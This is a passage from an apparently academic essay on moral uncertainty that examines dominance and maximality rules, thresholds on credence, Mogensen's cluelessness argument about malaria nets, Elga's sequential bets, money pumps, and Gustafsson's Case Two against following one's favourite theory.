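If someone has any credence in the last view, saving the five doesn't dominate the lottery. Sung grants this and defends a narrower conclusion, that nobody should simply save the one. Dominance seems to support that conclusion if the lottery view implies that saving the one outright is at least as bad as saving the five outright. This is plausible, since saving the one outright denies a chance of rescue to five people rather than one. But Sung also mentions that someone might have some credence in an obligation to save the few, which would block even the narrower conclusion.

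For a rescuer who must still choose between saving the five and holding a lottery, Sung suggests maximising expected choiceworthiness or following the most credible of the remaining principles. A rescuer who maximised expected choiceworthiness might hold a lottery between groups of 1,000,001 and 1,000,000 people, but save the larger group outright if the choice were between 1,000,000 people and one. So even in a case that seems well suited to dominance, the agent may need a more contested rule to decide what to do.

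### Can a threshold help?

An agent could restore the dominance rule's verdicts by ignoring every theory with a credence below some threshold. Tarsney observes that some credences are so close to zero that the reasons they generate are not worth counting. But a fixed threshold doesn't account for stakes. People insure their houses against fire even when the annual risk is well below 1%. Similarly, a theory with a credence of 0.5% might imply that a common practice is an atrocity.

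Many dominance arguments also rely on unlikely theories for their reasons. In Ross's case, the theory has a credence of 0.01. With a threshold of 0.02, he would drop it and keep nihilism, so he would have no reason to prefer either direction.

A threshold might seem to help in other cases. Sung considers an agent who could save two people from a burning building by giving up her own life. The agent is almost certain that she is permitted to stay outside, but has a slight credence in act utilitarianism, which requires her to go in. If only moral reasons count, going in is at least as good on every theory and better on one, so dominance requires it. A threshold would remove this requirement by excluding utilitarianism. Sung has two other replies. One is to count the agent's reasons to stay alive, as MacAskill and Ord do, so that some theories favour staying outside. The other comes from Dan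 Moller, who holds that the reason to avoid moral risk is not always decisive. The agent could then sometimes choose a dominated option, and the dominance rule would become one consideration to weigh against others.

Adding a threshold also makes the rule sensitive to how an agent divides up her theories, which it wasn't before. Suppose an agent has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism. With a threshold of 1.5%, she would drop every version of prioritarianism, though together they hold 98% of her credence, and be left with utilitarianism.

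Adding up the credence of all the theories that favour an option avoids the problem with splitting. The rule could exclude X if some theory ranks Y higher and the theories that rank X higher have a total credence below 2%. But this version brings back the cycle. Suppose the town is 97% confident that its three buildings are equally good, and divides the rest of its credence equally among three theories without gaps.

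| Theory | Credence | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.97 | – | – | – |
| Theory 1 | 0.01 | Library | Theatre | Park |
| Theory 2 | 0.01 | Theatre | Park | Library |
| Theory 3 | 0.01 | Park | Library | Theatre |

Only Theory 2 ranks the theatre above the library, so opposition to the library is below 2% and the rule excludes the theatre. By the same reasoning, the rule excludes the park when comparing it with the theatre, and the library when comparing it with the park. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet found the same pattern in majority voting. It arises here because the rule ignores a theory when comparing one pair of options but relies on it when comparing another.

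An agent could instead use her judgement to list only the theories that thoughtful people hold. This would uncontroversially remove the theory about obligatory torture. But Tarsney gives reasons to be wary of relying on moral consensus. People in many times and places accepted slavery, infant exposure and arranged marriage, which are now widely condemned, while older demands about family honour and chastity have weakened or disappeared. He infers that later generations will probably find some current moral beliefs absurd, including some that even the most reflective people today would not think to question. A list based on current opinion may therefore leave out a theory that people later come to accept.

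The agent's choice of theories can be a contested premise, depending on which theories it leaves out. Leaving out a theory that makes torture obligatory is uncontested, but informed people defend using lotteries to decide whom to rescue, and also the view that some goods are incomparable, so leaving out either of these is contested. If the agent includes them, the dominance rule will support fewer conclusions about rescues and donations, where its conclusions seemed most surprising.

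### Theories that disagree about risk

Most hard choices involve uncertain facts as well as uncertain morality. The dominance rule handles this by using each theory's overall verdict on each option, given what the agent believes about the facts. Tarsney defends this two-stage procedure in his dissertation, arguing that dominance would almost never apply if the agent instead compared options under every combination of a moral theory and a state of the world. A donation might, through bad luck, do more harm than good, and in that state even a theory that favours generosity would favour buying the television. He adds that theories come with their own methods for dealing with factual uncertainty, often much stronger than dominance. A utilitarian, for example, can compare expected welfare.

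Some moral theories have no settled method for evaluating risky acts. A theory that absolutely forbids killing innocent people clearly forbids an act that is certain to kill one, but its implications are less clear for a driver on an ordinary trip, who has only a minute chance of killing someone. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether such theories can be extended to risky acts without absurd results. The agent can include several versions of the theory with different attitudes to risk, but each added version might block a dominance argument.

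A puzzle also arises when each theory's attitude to risk is clear. Suppose the charity must choose between two plans, L and M, whose results depend on whether the year is wet or dry. Wet and dry years are equally likely. A plan's value is its average result on T1 and its worst result on the more cautious T2. Each pair shows the value of a result on T1, then on T2.

| Plan | Wet year | Dry year | T1's verdict | T2's verdict |
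|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | (3, 0) | (0, 10) | 1.5 | 0 |
| M | (0, 2) | (7, 2) | 3.5 | 2 |

Both theories rank M above L, so the dominance rule excludes L. Suppose the charity gives the two theories equal weight. In a wet year, L's result has a weighted total of 1.5 and M's has 1. In a dry year, L's has 5 and M's has 4.5. The charity would therefore prefer L's result whatever the weather, but the dominance rule requires it to choose M. The same conflict arises for any weight on T1 between 0.4 and about 0.53. The charity has to give up either the principle of avoiding a plan that every theory ranks lower or the principle of avoiding a plan whose result will be worse whatever happens.

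In *Against Moral Hedging*, Nissan-Rozen (2015) gives a counterexample to maximising expected moral value and to a wider family of rules. He suggests that these rules fail because they falsely assume that moral value is comparable across theories. MacAskill and colleagues describe his argument as an attempt to show that nobody can plausibly take moral and factual uncertainty into account at the same time.

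The charity's problem fits this diagnosis. It arises only because the charity compares the theories' values by weighting them equally. Without any weighting, neither plan's result dominates the other's in a wet year or a dry one, so nothing conflicts with the verdict for M. An agent who uses only the dominance rule therefore avoids the problem, but one who uses maximality can face it if her range of weights is as narrow as 0.45 to 0.5.

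MacAskill and colleagues reply to Nissan-Rozen that someone who takes moral uncertainty seriously, and is unsure how averse to risk she morally ought to be, shouldn't accept the premise he calls Standard Dominance. They think his argument has no force without that premise. The charity could similarly reply that comparing the plans after the weather is known leaves out T2's objection to L, which is that L exposes the ecosystem to a 50% chance of getting nothing. On this reply, M is better because T2 counts that risk against L even if the year turns out to be dry.

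The reply works if attitudes to risk are part of what moral theories disagree about. They might instead belong to a general theory of rational choice that applies to every moral theory. If that theory were risk-neutral, T2 would also value each plan at its average, 5 for L and 2 for M, while T1 would still favour M by 3.5 to 1.5. The dominance rule would then exclude neither plan. So even a verdict on which both theories seem to agree may depend on a dispute about risk that decision theorists have not resolved.

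## Which weightings count, and how many options survive

If dominance arguments rely on unstated exchange rates, an agent may do better to state them, and maximality lets her do so with a set of admissible weightings. Someone still has to choose the set. A wide set is easy to accept because it includes almost everyone's preferred weighting, but it rules out few options. A narrow set rules out more options, but anyone whose preferred weighting is left out can reasonably ask why.

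### Choosing the set

If an agent's evidence doesn't support an exact credence in a moral theory, her set of weightings can include every credence the evidence allows. Philosophers disagree about which credences those are. Mogensen discusses Roger White's proposal that a person's credences should cover every objective chance her evidence leaves open, and James Joyce's counterexample to it. In Joyce's example, someone draws a coin from an urn in which every coin biased towards grey has a partner equally biased towards black. The coin's chance of landing grey could be almost anything, yet a credence of exactly ½ seems right. So White's proposal makes some sets too wide, and Joyce doesn't offer a replacement. The proposal is even harder to apply in ethics, since moral theories don't have objective chances of being true.

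Mogensen adds that people can't always tell what their evidence is, so an agent might not know which credences belong in her set even if she had responded to her evidence perfectly. The set also has exact limits, so an agent who puts her credence between 0.4 and 0.6 now has two unsupported numbers instead of one. Mogensen mentions that credences could belong to the set by degrees, but the agent would still need a cut-off to apply maximality.

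In Riedener's theorem, the set contains exactly the value functions that fit the agent's comparisons. This suggests that she can build the set by starting with every weighting and removing those that conflict with a comparison she is confident in. Suppose the charity would rather build its clinic than restore a wetland half the planned size. If the clinic is worth 10 on T1 and the smaller wetland is worth 5 on T2, this preference rules out any weight on T1 below 1/3. If the charity would also rather restore the full wetland than build a clinic half as good, that rules out any weight above 2/3. The method relies on the contested assumption that such comparisons are evidence about the exchange rate, and don't just reflect habit or the way someone described the options. People who judge the cases differently will get different sets.

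A hospital can't easily base its protocol on one person's judgements. It might consult a panel of moral philosophers and admit every weighting that any of them accepts, but then it has to decide who belongs on the panel. Riedener quotes Edward Gracely, who calls comparisons between theories "essentially meaningless", and John Broome, who thinks most pairs of theories about value have no sensible average. Gracely would presumably refuse to give a weighting. If the hospital leaves him out, it takes sides in the dispute over whether theories are comparable. If it treats his refusal as a reason to admit every weighting, maximality rules out only the options that dominance already rules out. Consulting more experts never narrows the set of weightings, so the hospital tends to get less guidance the more widely it asks. It could drop the most extreme answers, but then it would have to decide how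 many, and an unusual view in ethics isn't necessarily a mistake.

The least demanding method excludes only extreme exchange rates, such as those that make one theory's unit worth more than 1,000 of another's. Since the size of each unit is arbitrary, this limit means nothing until someone ties it to an example, such as the judgement that no wetland matters more than 1,000 clinics. Most people would probably accept that judgement, but someone who thinks that no amount of human health could make up for the loss of an ecosystem would reject it and think that the limit excludes the correct view.

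### Theories that can't be weighted

All these methods assume that each theory supplies numbers to weight. Riedener quotes Jacob Ross's claim that anyone can construct such numbers for a theory that covers risky choices and meets minimal coherence conditions. The usual construction uses gambles: if a theory ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C should be exactly as good as B, and its odds show how far B lies from each. Riedener argues that many deontological theories, on which duties and rights matter as well as results, don't meet the conditions this construction needs.

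One condition is continuity. Suppose that, on some theory, taking more than a 1% risk of killing someone for a minor pleasure violates that person's rights, and avoiding a violation always matters more than anything else at stake. Riedener compares three acts. The best is taking a 1% risk of killing Juliette, the next best is taking a 1% risk of killing both Lenardo and Valerine, and the worst is killing Juliette for certain. If numbers represented this theory, a gamble that almost always led to the best act and very rarely to the worst would be nearly as good as the best act, and so better than the middle one. But even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the worst act raises Juliette's overall risk to about 1.1%, which violates her rights, so the theory ranks the gamble below the middle act. The same is true for any nonzero chance of the worst act.

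Thresholds like this seem natural in deontology. Riedener's other example is the view that one may kill an attacker to save ten people if the attacker is guilty beyond reasonable doubt. If that means at most a 3% chance that he is innocent, the view violates continuity in the same way.

Theories about fairness often violate another condition, independence, which requires that mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is better. Suppose Care and Helen both have a claim to something that can't be divided, and Care's claim is twice as strong. Such a theory ranks giving it to Care above giving it to Helen. But it ranks a lottery with a two-thirds chance for Care and a one-third chance for Helen above both, because the lottery is fairer. No values assigned to the two outcomes can produce this ranking, because the lottery's expected value is a weighted average of those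 values and can't exceed the higher one.

The first of several repairs Riedener considers is to describe the outcomes more finely, so that Juliette's death after a violation of her rights differs from her death without one. This works for some other problems. For example, some population views that compare two worlds only by the welfare of people who exist in both can rank four worlds in a circle. The circle disappears if the description of each world includes the alternative that the agent rejected. But finer descriptions don't restore continuity, because they require the theory to rank a gamble in which Juliette might die either with or without a violation of her rights. Nobody can face such a gamble, since whether an act violates her rights depends on the risk the agent takes and not on how things turn out. A theory designed to guide choices doesn't need to rank options that nobody could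 choose.

Another repair replaces the threshold with a steep but gradual drop in value as the risk passes 1%. This restores continuity but not independence, and it changes the theory, which held that people either violate a right or don't.

The remaining repair is to invent rankings for the impossible options. This doesn't change the theory's practical advice to an agent who is certain of it, but it can change what she should do once she weighs the theory against others. If the worst of the three acts is at 0 and the best at 100, the invented rankings might place the middle act at 10 or at 90. Suppose a second theory, once weighted, favours the worst act over the middle one by 50 of these units. The agent should then choose the worst act if the middle one is at 10, and the middle act if it is at 90. Riedener points out that nothing in the original theory determines which placement is right.

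An agent could leave such theories out, but informed people hold them, and most of the remaining theories would judge acts by their results. She could instead allow every way of extending a theory, so that the middle act may lie anywhere between 0 and 100. This seems to fit maximality better, but every theory she treats this way widens the set. The dominance rule doesn't need the invented numbers, since it uses only each theory's ranking of the real options. Riedener thinks the difficulty is much less serious for theories about which outcomes are good, most of which satisfy his conditions.

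### Counting the options that dominance leaves

A simple model shows how much the minimal rules leave open. Suppose there are k theories, each ranks the options in a random order with no ties, and the orders are independent. Take any two options, X and Y. Each theory has an even chance of favouring Y, so Y dominates X with probability (½)ᵏ, and X dominates Y with the same probability. The chance that either dominates the other is therefore

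2 · (½)ᵏ = 2¹⁻ᵏ

which is ½ for two theories but only 1/16 for five.

To find how many of N options nothing dominates, line them up from best to worst on one of the theories. Only an option earlier in the line can dominate the i-th option. So the i-th option survives if, among the first i options, nothing dominates it on the other k − 1 theories. If M(i, k − 1) is the average number of survivors among i options on k − 1 theories, each of the i options has the same chance of being one of them, M(i, k − 1)/i. Adding up these chances gives

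M(N, k) = M(1, k − 1)/1 + M(2, k − 1)/2 + … + M(N, k − 1)/N

with M(N, 1) = 1, because a single theory leaves only its favourite.

| Theories | Chance that one of two options dominates the other | Average survivors out of 10 | Average survivors out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 5.1 | 29 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 6.9 | 76 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 8.1 | 157 |
| 10 | 1/512 | 9.9 | 765 |

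The mathematics comes from statistics and computer science, where the same question arises about points in space. *On the average number of maxima in a set of vectors and applications* (Bentley, Kung and colleagues, 1978) is the usual reference for the recursion, and *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (2009) contains a theorem with the same sum. The count is older than the 1978 paper. In *Maxima in hypercubes* (2005), Bai, Devroye and Hwang credit Ole Barndorff-Nielsen and Milton Sobel with an equivalent formula and list the 1978 paper among several later rederivations.

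For a fixed number of theories, the share of options that survive dominance falls as the list of options grows. With five theories, about 81% of ten options survive, but only 16% of 1,000. Dominance is therefore more useful for narrowing long lists than for choosing from short ones, and people usually have short lists by the time they think hard about a moral choice. Adding theories raises the share that survives. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) proves that, when the number of options N is large, dominance typically removes nothing once there are more than about 2·log₂N theories. For 1,000 options this threshold is about 20 theories, and at exactly 20 the expected number of dominated options is just under one.

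Real theories aren't independent, so the table is only a benchmark. If three of five theories always agree, they count as one for this purpose, and the average number of survivors out of 1,000 falls from 157 to 29. Partial agreement also reduces the number of survivors. If an option's values on two theories follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, the chance that one of two options dominates the other rises from one half to two thirds, while a correlation of −0.5 lowers it to one third. If two theories rank the options in exactly opposite orders, no option dominates another, and all 1,000 survive whatever the other theories imply. Bai and colleagues mention that Ivanin studied the average number of survivors when options' values on different theories are correlated.

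Ties generally make the dominance rule more useful, because a theory that permits nearly everything and ranks all permissible options equally rarely prevents one option from dominating another, as in the case of Jane's risotto. But people tend to discard options that look bad on every theory before they make a list. A hospital committee's shortlist probably consists of policies that somebody has a moral argument for, and dominance will remove fewer of those than of policies drawn at random.

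### What a narrower range adds

Maximality can exclude more, and with two theories only the lowest and highest admissible weights matter. Let θ be the angle, seen from the origin, between the points (w, 1 − w) for those two weights. If each option's values on the two theories are independent draws from the same normal distribution, the chance that one of two options excludes the other is 1 − θ/180°.

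| Admissible weights on T1 | Exchange rates, if credence is evenly split | Chance that one of two options excludes the other |
|---|---|---|
| All positive weights | Any | 50% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 1/9 to 9 | 57% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 3/7 to 7/3 | 76% |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 9/11 to 11/9 | 94% |
| Exactly 0.5 | 1 | 100% |

An agent who is evenly split and rules out exchange rates above 9 or below 1/9 makes a real commitment, but it settles only 57% of pairs, compared with 50% for dominance. To settle three quarters of pairs, she has to defend limits of about 7/3 and 3/7. In this model, excluding only extreme exchange rates, such as those above 999, settles almost no more pairs than dominance does.

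Such mild limits are most useful when options differ far more on one theory than on the other, which rarely happens in the model. The fish farm's options differed by 1,000 times as much on one theory as on the other, so even a very wide range was enough to settle that choice. Maximality with a wide range works well for lopsided choices and poorly for closely matched ones. A cautious rule should behave roughly this way, but the guidance an agent gets then depends on how lopsided her choices are, which she can't control.

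### Malaria nets and wishes

Mogensen applies maximality to the choice between donating to the Against Malaria Foundation and donating to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, where many people would think one option is clearly better. The Against Malaria Foundation pays for bed nets, and in 2018 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that it saved the life of a child under five for about $4,500. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children, such as a day as Batman's sidekick, at an average cost of about $7,500 each. Peter Singer has described such wishes as heart-warming but a poor use of money when the same donation could save a life.

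Mogensen agrees that saving a life is better than granting a wish, other things being equal. But a donor who cares impartially about all the consequences must also consider the later effects, and he thinks nearly all the difference in expected value comes from them. If the nets increase the population, they might damage the environment or speed up innovation, since more people have more ideas. Either could slightly change the risk of human extinction. Mogensen cites an estimate by Nick Bostrom that lowering this risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. On that estimate, saving one life is worth no more than lowering the risk of extinction by one in ten thousand trillion.

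Maximality requires the donor to give to the malaria charity only if doing so has higher expected value than giving to Make-A-Wish on every probability function she admits. She would have to rule out even a tiny net harm to humanity's long-term prospects. Mogensen thinks her evidence is too ambiguous for that, so giving to Make-A-Wish should have the higher expected value on at least one admissible function, and maximality permits her to give to either. This conflicts with Theron Pummer and Joe Horton's view that people who give should generally give where it does the most good, unless they have a special reason not to.

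The weak point is the claim that her set must be this wide. Mogensen says he can't prove it, partly because there is no accepted account of how imprecise credences should respond to evidence. He relies on an intuition he considers strong and widely shared, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who denies it. Tyler Cowen and Dale Dorsey have argued that the unforeseeable effects of two acts are very likely to cancel out when people compare them. If so, the comparison would depend on the lives saved, though Mogensen points to Greaves's criticism of this reply.

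Adding a third charity could change the result. If it beat Make-A-Wish on every admissible function but did not beat the malaria charity on every one, maximality would exclude only Make-A-Wish. E-admissibility would make that exclusion easier. Suppose bed nets do worse than Make-A-Wish on some probability function because it implies that the nets cause harmful population growth. A programme that supports family planning should then do better than Make-A-Wish on the same function. If some such alternative beats Make-A-Wish on each function where the nets do worse, Make-A-Wish is never best, so E-admissibility excludes it but maximality may not. Mogensen doubts that anyone can identify alternatives reliable enough for this argument.

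Mogensen expects the result to hold for GiveWell's other top charities. He is also sceptical that maximality would require people to fund work aimed directly at the distant future, since there is little evidence that such work succeeds. This analysis uses a single measure of value. A donor who was also unsure how to compare moral theories would have a wider set of weightings, and could exclude no more options than Mogensen's donor can.

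### Infectious incomparability

Gaps in a single moral theory's ranking of options can have the same effect as a wide range of probabilities. MacAskill devotes a chapter of his thesis to this problem, which he calls infectious incomparability. Roughly, if an agent has some credence in a theory that leaves two options unranked, she may be unable to rank them overall, even if she is nearly certain of a theory that does rank them.

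Whether the gap spreads in this way depends on its size. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.99 in a theory on which X is better than Y by 10, and 0.01 in a theory that leaves them incomparable. She can represent the gap by letting the difference on the second theory be anything from −d to d, measured in the first theory's units. The lead of X over Y is then at least

0.99·10 − 0.01·d

which is positive if d is less than 990. If the incomparability is mild, d is limited and the infection is often harmless. If it is radical, d has no limit, and no credence above zero is small enough to prevent the infection. An agent can restore the ranking by limiting d, but she is then ruling out some ways of comparing the values that the second theory regards as incomparable. Its supporters would object that no way of comparing them is correct.

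Infectious incomparability makes it harder to defend a wide set as the modest choice. Adding one extreme theory, or one extreme reading of a theory, can undo verdicts that every other member of the set supports, even if the addition seems like a small concession.

### Does maximality permit nearly everything?

One commenter on *Summary: Maximal Cluelessness*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about Mogensen's paper, worried that maximality would "overgeneralize" and require very little of anyone. People have strong self-interested reasons both for and against having children, and it is unclear how to weigh them, so some admissible probability function will probably favour each choice. Similarly, social science rarely settles which public policy is best, so a planner who wants to do good could permissibly adopt many different policies.

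The policy example seems more damaging than the one about children. Many people already think it can be reasonable either to have children or not to, so a rule that required one or the other would be more surprising than one that allowed both. But the planner has to justify her choice to the people it burdens, and it isn't much of a justification that some probability function favours the policy if others favour its repeal.

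The philosopher Richard Chappell made a stronger objection in the same discussion. If the malaria charity might do more harm than good in the long run, an organisation with exactly the opposite effects might do more good than harm. Maximality would then imply that a benevolent donor may support a "For Malaria Foundation", which Chappell thinks is surely false. He concludes that people should reject the intuition that their credences must be so imprecise.

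The objection requires a slightly stronger claim than Mogensen's conclusion. The malaria charity could be worse than Make-A-Wish on some admissible function and still better than doing nothing, and then its exact opposite would be worse than doing nothing. But anyone who thinks that long-run effects swamp the lives saved will find it hard to rule out that the charity does net harm. Another commenter replied that a real organisation that spread malaria deliberately would have bad indirect effects. Chappell answered that readers could instead imagine an organisation whose effects were stipulated to be the exact opposite of the charity's.

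Some defenders accept the permissive result. One commenter, who donates to malaria charities, thought the charities might do net harm because the people they save will eat animals from factory farms. Another suspected the objectors of motivated reasoning, since people's need for guidance isn't evidence about what bed nets will do. This is a fair reply to anyone who narrows the set just to get an answer. But confidence in a verdict can also be a good reason to doubt premises that conflict with it, and the premise about how wide the set is rests on an intuition too.

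Mogensen largely agreed with Chappell that something in the argument must be false, but he was inclined to blame maximality, not imprecise credences. He still thought the evidence doesn't rule out probability functions on which the malaria charity does badly, but he suggested that maximality gives these functions "too much of a say". Under maximality, a single admissible function can block a verdict that all the others support, even if the agent takes it less seriously than the others. He and David Thorstad have considered rules, inspired by voting theory, that measure how much of the set of admissible functions favours each option, but he wrote that the two of them weren't especially convinced by these rules.

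Chappell proposes instead to assign a precise probability to each function in the set and average them. Defenders of imprecision reply that these higher-order probabilities are often just as arbitrary as the choice of a single function. In one exchange, a commenter suggested modelling the extra risk of catastrophe from 0.1°C of warming with a beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters 0.0001 and 100. The average risk is then about one in a million, and changing 100 to 200 halves it. To avoid this choice, the commenter proposed treating the second parameter as equally likely to be anything from 10 to 1,000, which gives an average of about 0.47 in a million. But if its logarithm is equally likely to be anything in the corresponding range, the average is about 2.1 in a million, more than four times as high. Both versions express ignorance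 about the parameter, and the example gives no reason to prefer either.

The same commenter argued that refusing to choose is arbitrary too, because someone who ignores an uncertain effect is in practice valuing it at zero. This is a good objection to leaving the effect out, but maximality takes every admissible value of the effect into account.

One compromise keeps some imprecision by letting the agent use several sets of higher-order probabilities and accept a verdict if it holds on all of them. Suppose that bed nets beat wishes by 10 on some functions and lose by 10 on the rest. If the agent gives the favourable functions a total probability of between 0.6 and 0.9, the nets lead by between 2 and 8, and maximality requires her to choose them. This is maximality with a narrower set, and the narrowing comes from a new premise, that the favourable functions are more credible than the unfavourable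 ones. An agent who believes this premise should include it, but the compromise gives other agents no reason to believe it.

The compromise is harder to apply to moral theories. Averaging probabilities gives a definite answer once the agent has chosen the higher-order probabilities, but averaging exchange rates can give opposite answers depending on which theory's units she holds fixed. So if exchange rates make her set too wide, she will usually have to narrow it with further comparisons of cases, such as the charity's judgement about the smaller wetland, and defend each comparison.

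## When permitted choices add up to a plan that every theory ranks lower

The examples so far have mostly involved a single choice. An agent who makes several can end up worse off than she needed to be, even if the rule she follows permits each choice. The best-known case concerns uncertain facts. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines someone who cares only about money and knows that she will receive two offers, one straight after the other:

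- Bet A: she loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B: she wins $15 if it rains tomorrow and loses $10 if it doesn't.

If she takes both, she gains $5 whatever the weather. If she refuses both, she gets nothing.

If the probability of rain is p, Bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p dollars and Bet B has an expected value of 25p − 10 dollars. Someone with an exact credence should take A if p is below 0.6 and B if p is above 0.4. Every probability meets at least one of these conditions, so she should never refuse both bets.

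Elga's agent has only vague evidence about rain, and her credence in it ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Maximality permits her to refuse A, because A loses $5 on average if the probability of rain is 0.8. It also permits her to refuse B, because B loses $7.50 on average if the probability is 0.1. Elga thinks no perfectly rational agent would refuse both. He also thinks every rule that prevents this has some other serious fault, and he concludes that perfectly rational agents have exact credences.

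*Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (Lennertz 2022) notes that Peter Hammond and Teddy Seidenfeld had described similar cases earlier without treating them as decisive. People still disagree about whether they are. A July 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post, which shares its title, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, with Elga's paper, endorses Elga's conclusion and uses it to dismiss an argument that impartial altruists have no justification for preferring any action over another.

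The charity can face the same problem without any uncertainty about facts. Suppose a donor offers to fund a road to remote villages, worth 15 on T1 and −10 on T2. The next day another donor offers to fund a nature reserve on farmland, worth −10 on T1 and 15 on T2. Refusing an offer is worth 0 on both theories, and the values of the two projects add up. Neither project dominates refusing, so the dominance rule permits the charity to refuse each. Maximality does too, if the weight on T1 can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. But the two projects together are worth 5 on each theory, so the charity does worse on both theories if it refuses both offers.

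### Money pumps

The charity can also lose something it already has. Suppose it has the money to build its clinic, worth (10, 0). It accepts an offer to restore the wetland instead, which is worth (0, 10). It then accepts an offer to give up the restoration for a clinic on the site where building would damage a pond, which is worth (10, −1). Both rules permit both swaps, but the charity has exchanged its clinic for one that is no better on T1 and worse on T2.

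Philosophers call such cases money pumps. In the classic example, someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. She trades A for C and C for B, then pays a small sum to get A back. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses money pumps to defend every axiom of expected utility theory, including the requirement that preferences be complete.

The money-pump argument is weaker against incomplete preferences than against cyclic ones. Someone with cyclic preferences prefers what she gets in every trade, so her own preferences lead her to the loss. The charity, by contrast, could have kept its clinic without violating its principles. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, acknowledge that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences. One such assumption is that a rule is faulty if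 it merely permits a bad series of choices.

### Gustafsson's Case Two

Some rules for moral uncertainty not only permit a bad series of choices but require it. Gustafsson and Torpman had defended following one's favourite theory partly on the ground that it is immune to money pumps. But in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) finds that the rule faces a similar problem.

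In his Case Two, an agent has a credence of ½ in each of two theories. She is about to read a new paper with a strong argument for one of them, but doesn't know which. Her credence in that theory will then rise to ½ + e, where e is less than ¼. Her options depend on what she learns:

| Point of choice | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| a: the argument favours T1 | (5, 1) | (4, 4) |
| b: the argument favours T2 | (1, 5) | (4, 4) |

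A plan specifies what to choose at each point of choice that she may reach. To evaluate a plan on T1, Gustafsson assumes that T1 is true and asks how likely she then is to reach each point. She has an even chance of reaching a, but if T1 is true, a strong argument in its favour is more likely:

P(a | T1) = P(T1 | a) · P(a) / P(T1) = (½ + e) · ½ / ½ = ½ + e

The chance of reaching b if T1 is true is therefore ½ − e. On T1, the plan of going up at both points has an expected value of

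(½ + e) · 5 + (½ − e) · 1 = 3 + 4e

By symmetry, it has the same value on T2. Going down at both points is worth 4 on each theory, which is more than 3 + 4e because e is less than ¼. If e is 0.1, the four plans have these values:

| Plan | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|
| Up at a, up at b | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Up at a, down at b | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Down at a, up at b | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Down at a, down at b | 4 | 4 |

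Going up at both points violates what Gustafsson calls the Weak Principle of Theory-Conditional Plan Dominance. Under this principle, an agent should not follow a plan if another available plan has a higher expected value on every theory in which she has some credence. It needs no exchange rate between theories because it compares plans only within each theory.

Someone might object that the agent should use her present even odds of reaching a, whichever theory is true. Going up at both points would then be worth 3, which is still less than 4. But Gustafsson shows that a principle based on even odds would forbid too much. He changes the values of going down to (2, 6) at a and (6, 2) at b, and supposes that the new argument raises her credence in the favoured theory to ¾. If the theories share a scale, going up at either point has an expected value of 4, and going down has 3. The principle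 based on even odds would still forbid going up at both points, because on each theory that plan would be worth 3 and the opposite plan 4. With conditional probabilities, going up at both points is worth 4 and the opposite plan 3, which matches the expected values at each point.

It is also odd that her options depend on which theory the paper supports. Gustafsson removes this feature in a longer case where a separate random event sets the stakes. On each theory, following her favourite theory is then worth 5 + 3e, and always going down is worth 6, which is more because e is below ⅓.

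### Requiring the worse plan and permitting it

An agent who follows her favourite theory must go up at a, where T1 is her favourite, and at b, where T2 is. Borda scoring also requires this. At a, going up beats its only rival on T1 and loses to it on T2, so its expected score is (½ + e) − (½ − e) = 2e, while going down scores −2e. Rescaling the theories to equal ranges or equal variances also requires going up, because with only two options it makes the difference in value between them the same on each theory. Gustafsson proves that all these rules require a plan that every theory ranks below another.

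He doesn't discuss the dominance rule or maximality, so what follows about them is an inference from his case. Neither option dominates the other at either point, so the dominance rule, applied one step at a time, permits the agent to go up at both points but doesn't require it.

Under maximality, the result depends on the range of exchange rates the agent accepts. With a weight of w on T1, going up at a is worth 5w + (1 − w), which exceeds 4 only if w is above ¾. If e is 0.1, her credence in T1 at a is 0.6, so going up is better only if one unit on T1 is worth more than two units on T2. At b, going up is better only if one unit on T2 is worth more than two units on T1. An agent who accepts exchange rates from ⅓ to 3 may go up at either point, but one who accepts only rates from ⅔ to 3/2 must go down at both.

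No single exchange rate supports going up at both points, so an agent who does relies on one rate at a and a very different one at b. Elga's agent similarly refuses one bet because rain might be likely and the other because it might be unlikely. Gustafsson notes that maximising expected choiceworthiness always satisfies his principle if the exchange rate stays the same, even if the rate is arbitrary.

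He also argues that a rule without exchange rates can do better only if it takes account of options that are no longer available. Otherwise, the only information it can use at a is that two theories disagree and one is slightly more credible. He finds it hard to see how a conscientious person could do anything but follow the more credible one. Defenders of minimal rules can reject this step because they think a slight lead in credence doesn't settle the choice.

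Permitting a bad plan is less serious than requiring it, because the agent can avoid the plan without breaking the rule. But the dominance rule was attractive mainly because nobody has to accept an option that is worse on every theory. It is awkward if the rule permits such an option when it is split into two choices.

### Can an agent simply accept the result?

Some philosophers think it can be rational to refuse both of Elga's bets. Elga reports that Levi accepted this consequence of his own theory because he thought an agent did not have to use the same probabilities in both decisions. In *Credal Dilemmas* (2014), Sarah Moss argues that choices made over time are evidence for imprecise credences, not against them.

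Lennertz quotes an example from Moss in which your elderly mother must move in with you or with your sister in a distant city, and you can't tell where she would be happier. You decide that she will probably be happier with you. A friend offers you 5,000 frequent flyer miles for five local bus tickets, and you refuse because your mother would use the tickets. The next morning you have second thoughts, although you have learned nothing new. Another friend offers you six bus tickets for 5,000 miles, and you refuse because you expect to need the miles for visits. If you had made both trades, you would have gained a ticket. Moss thinks you did nothing irrational, even if you knew that both offers were coming.

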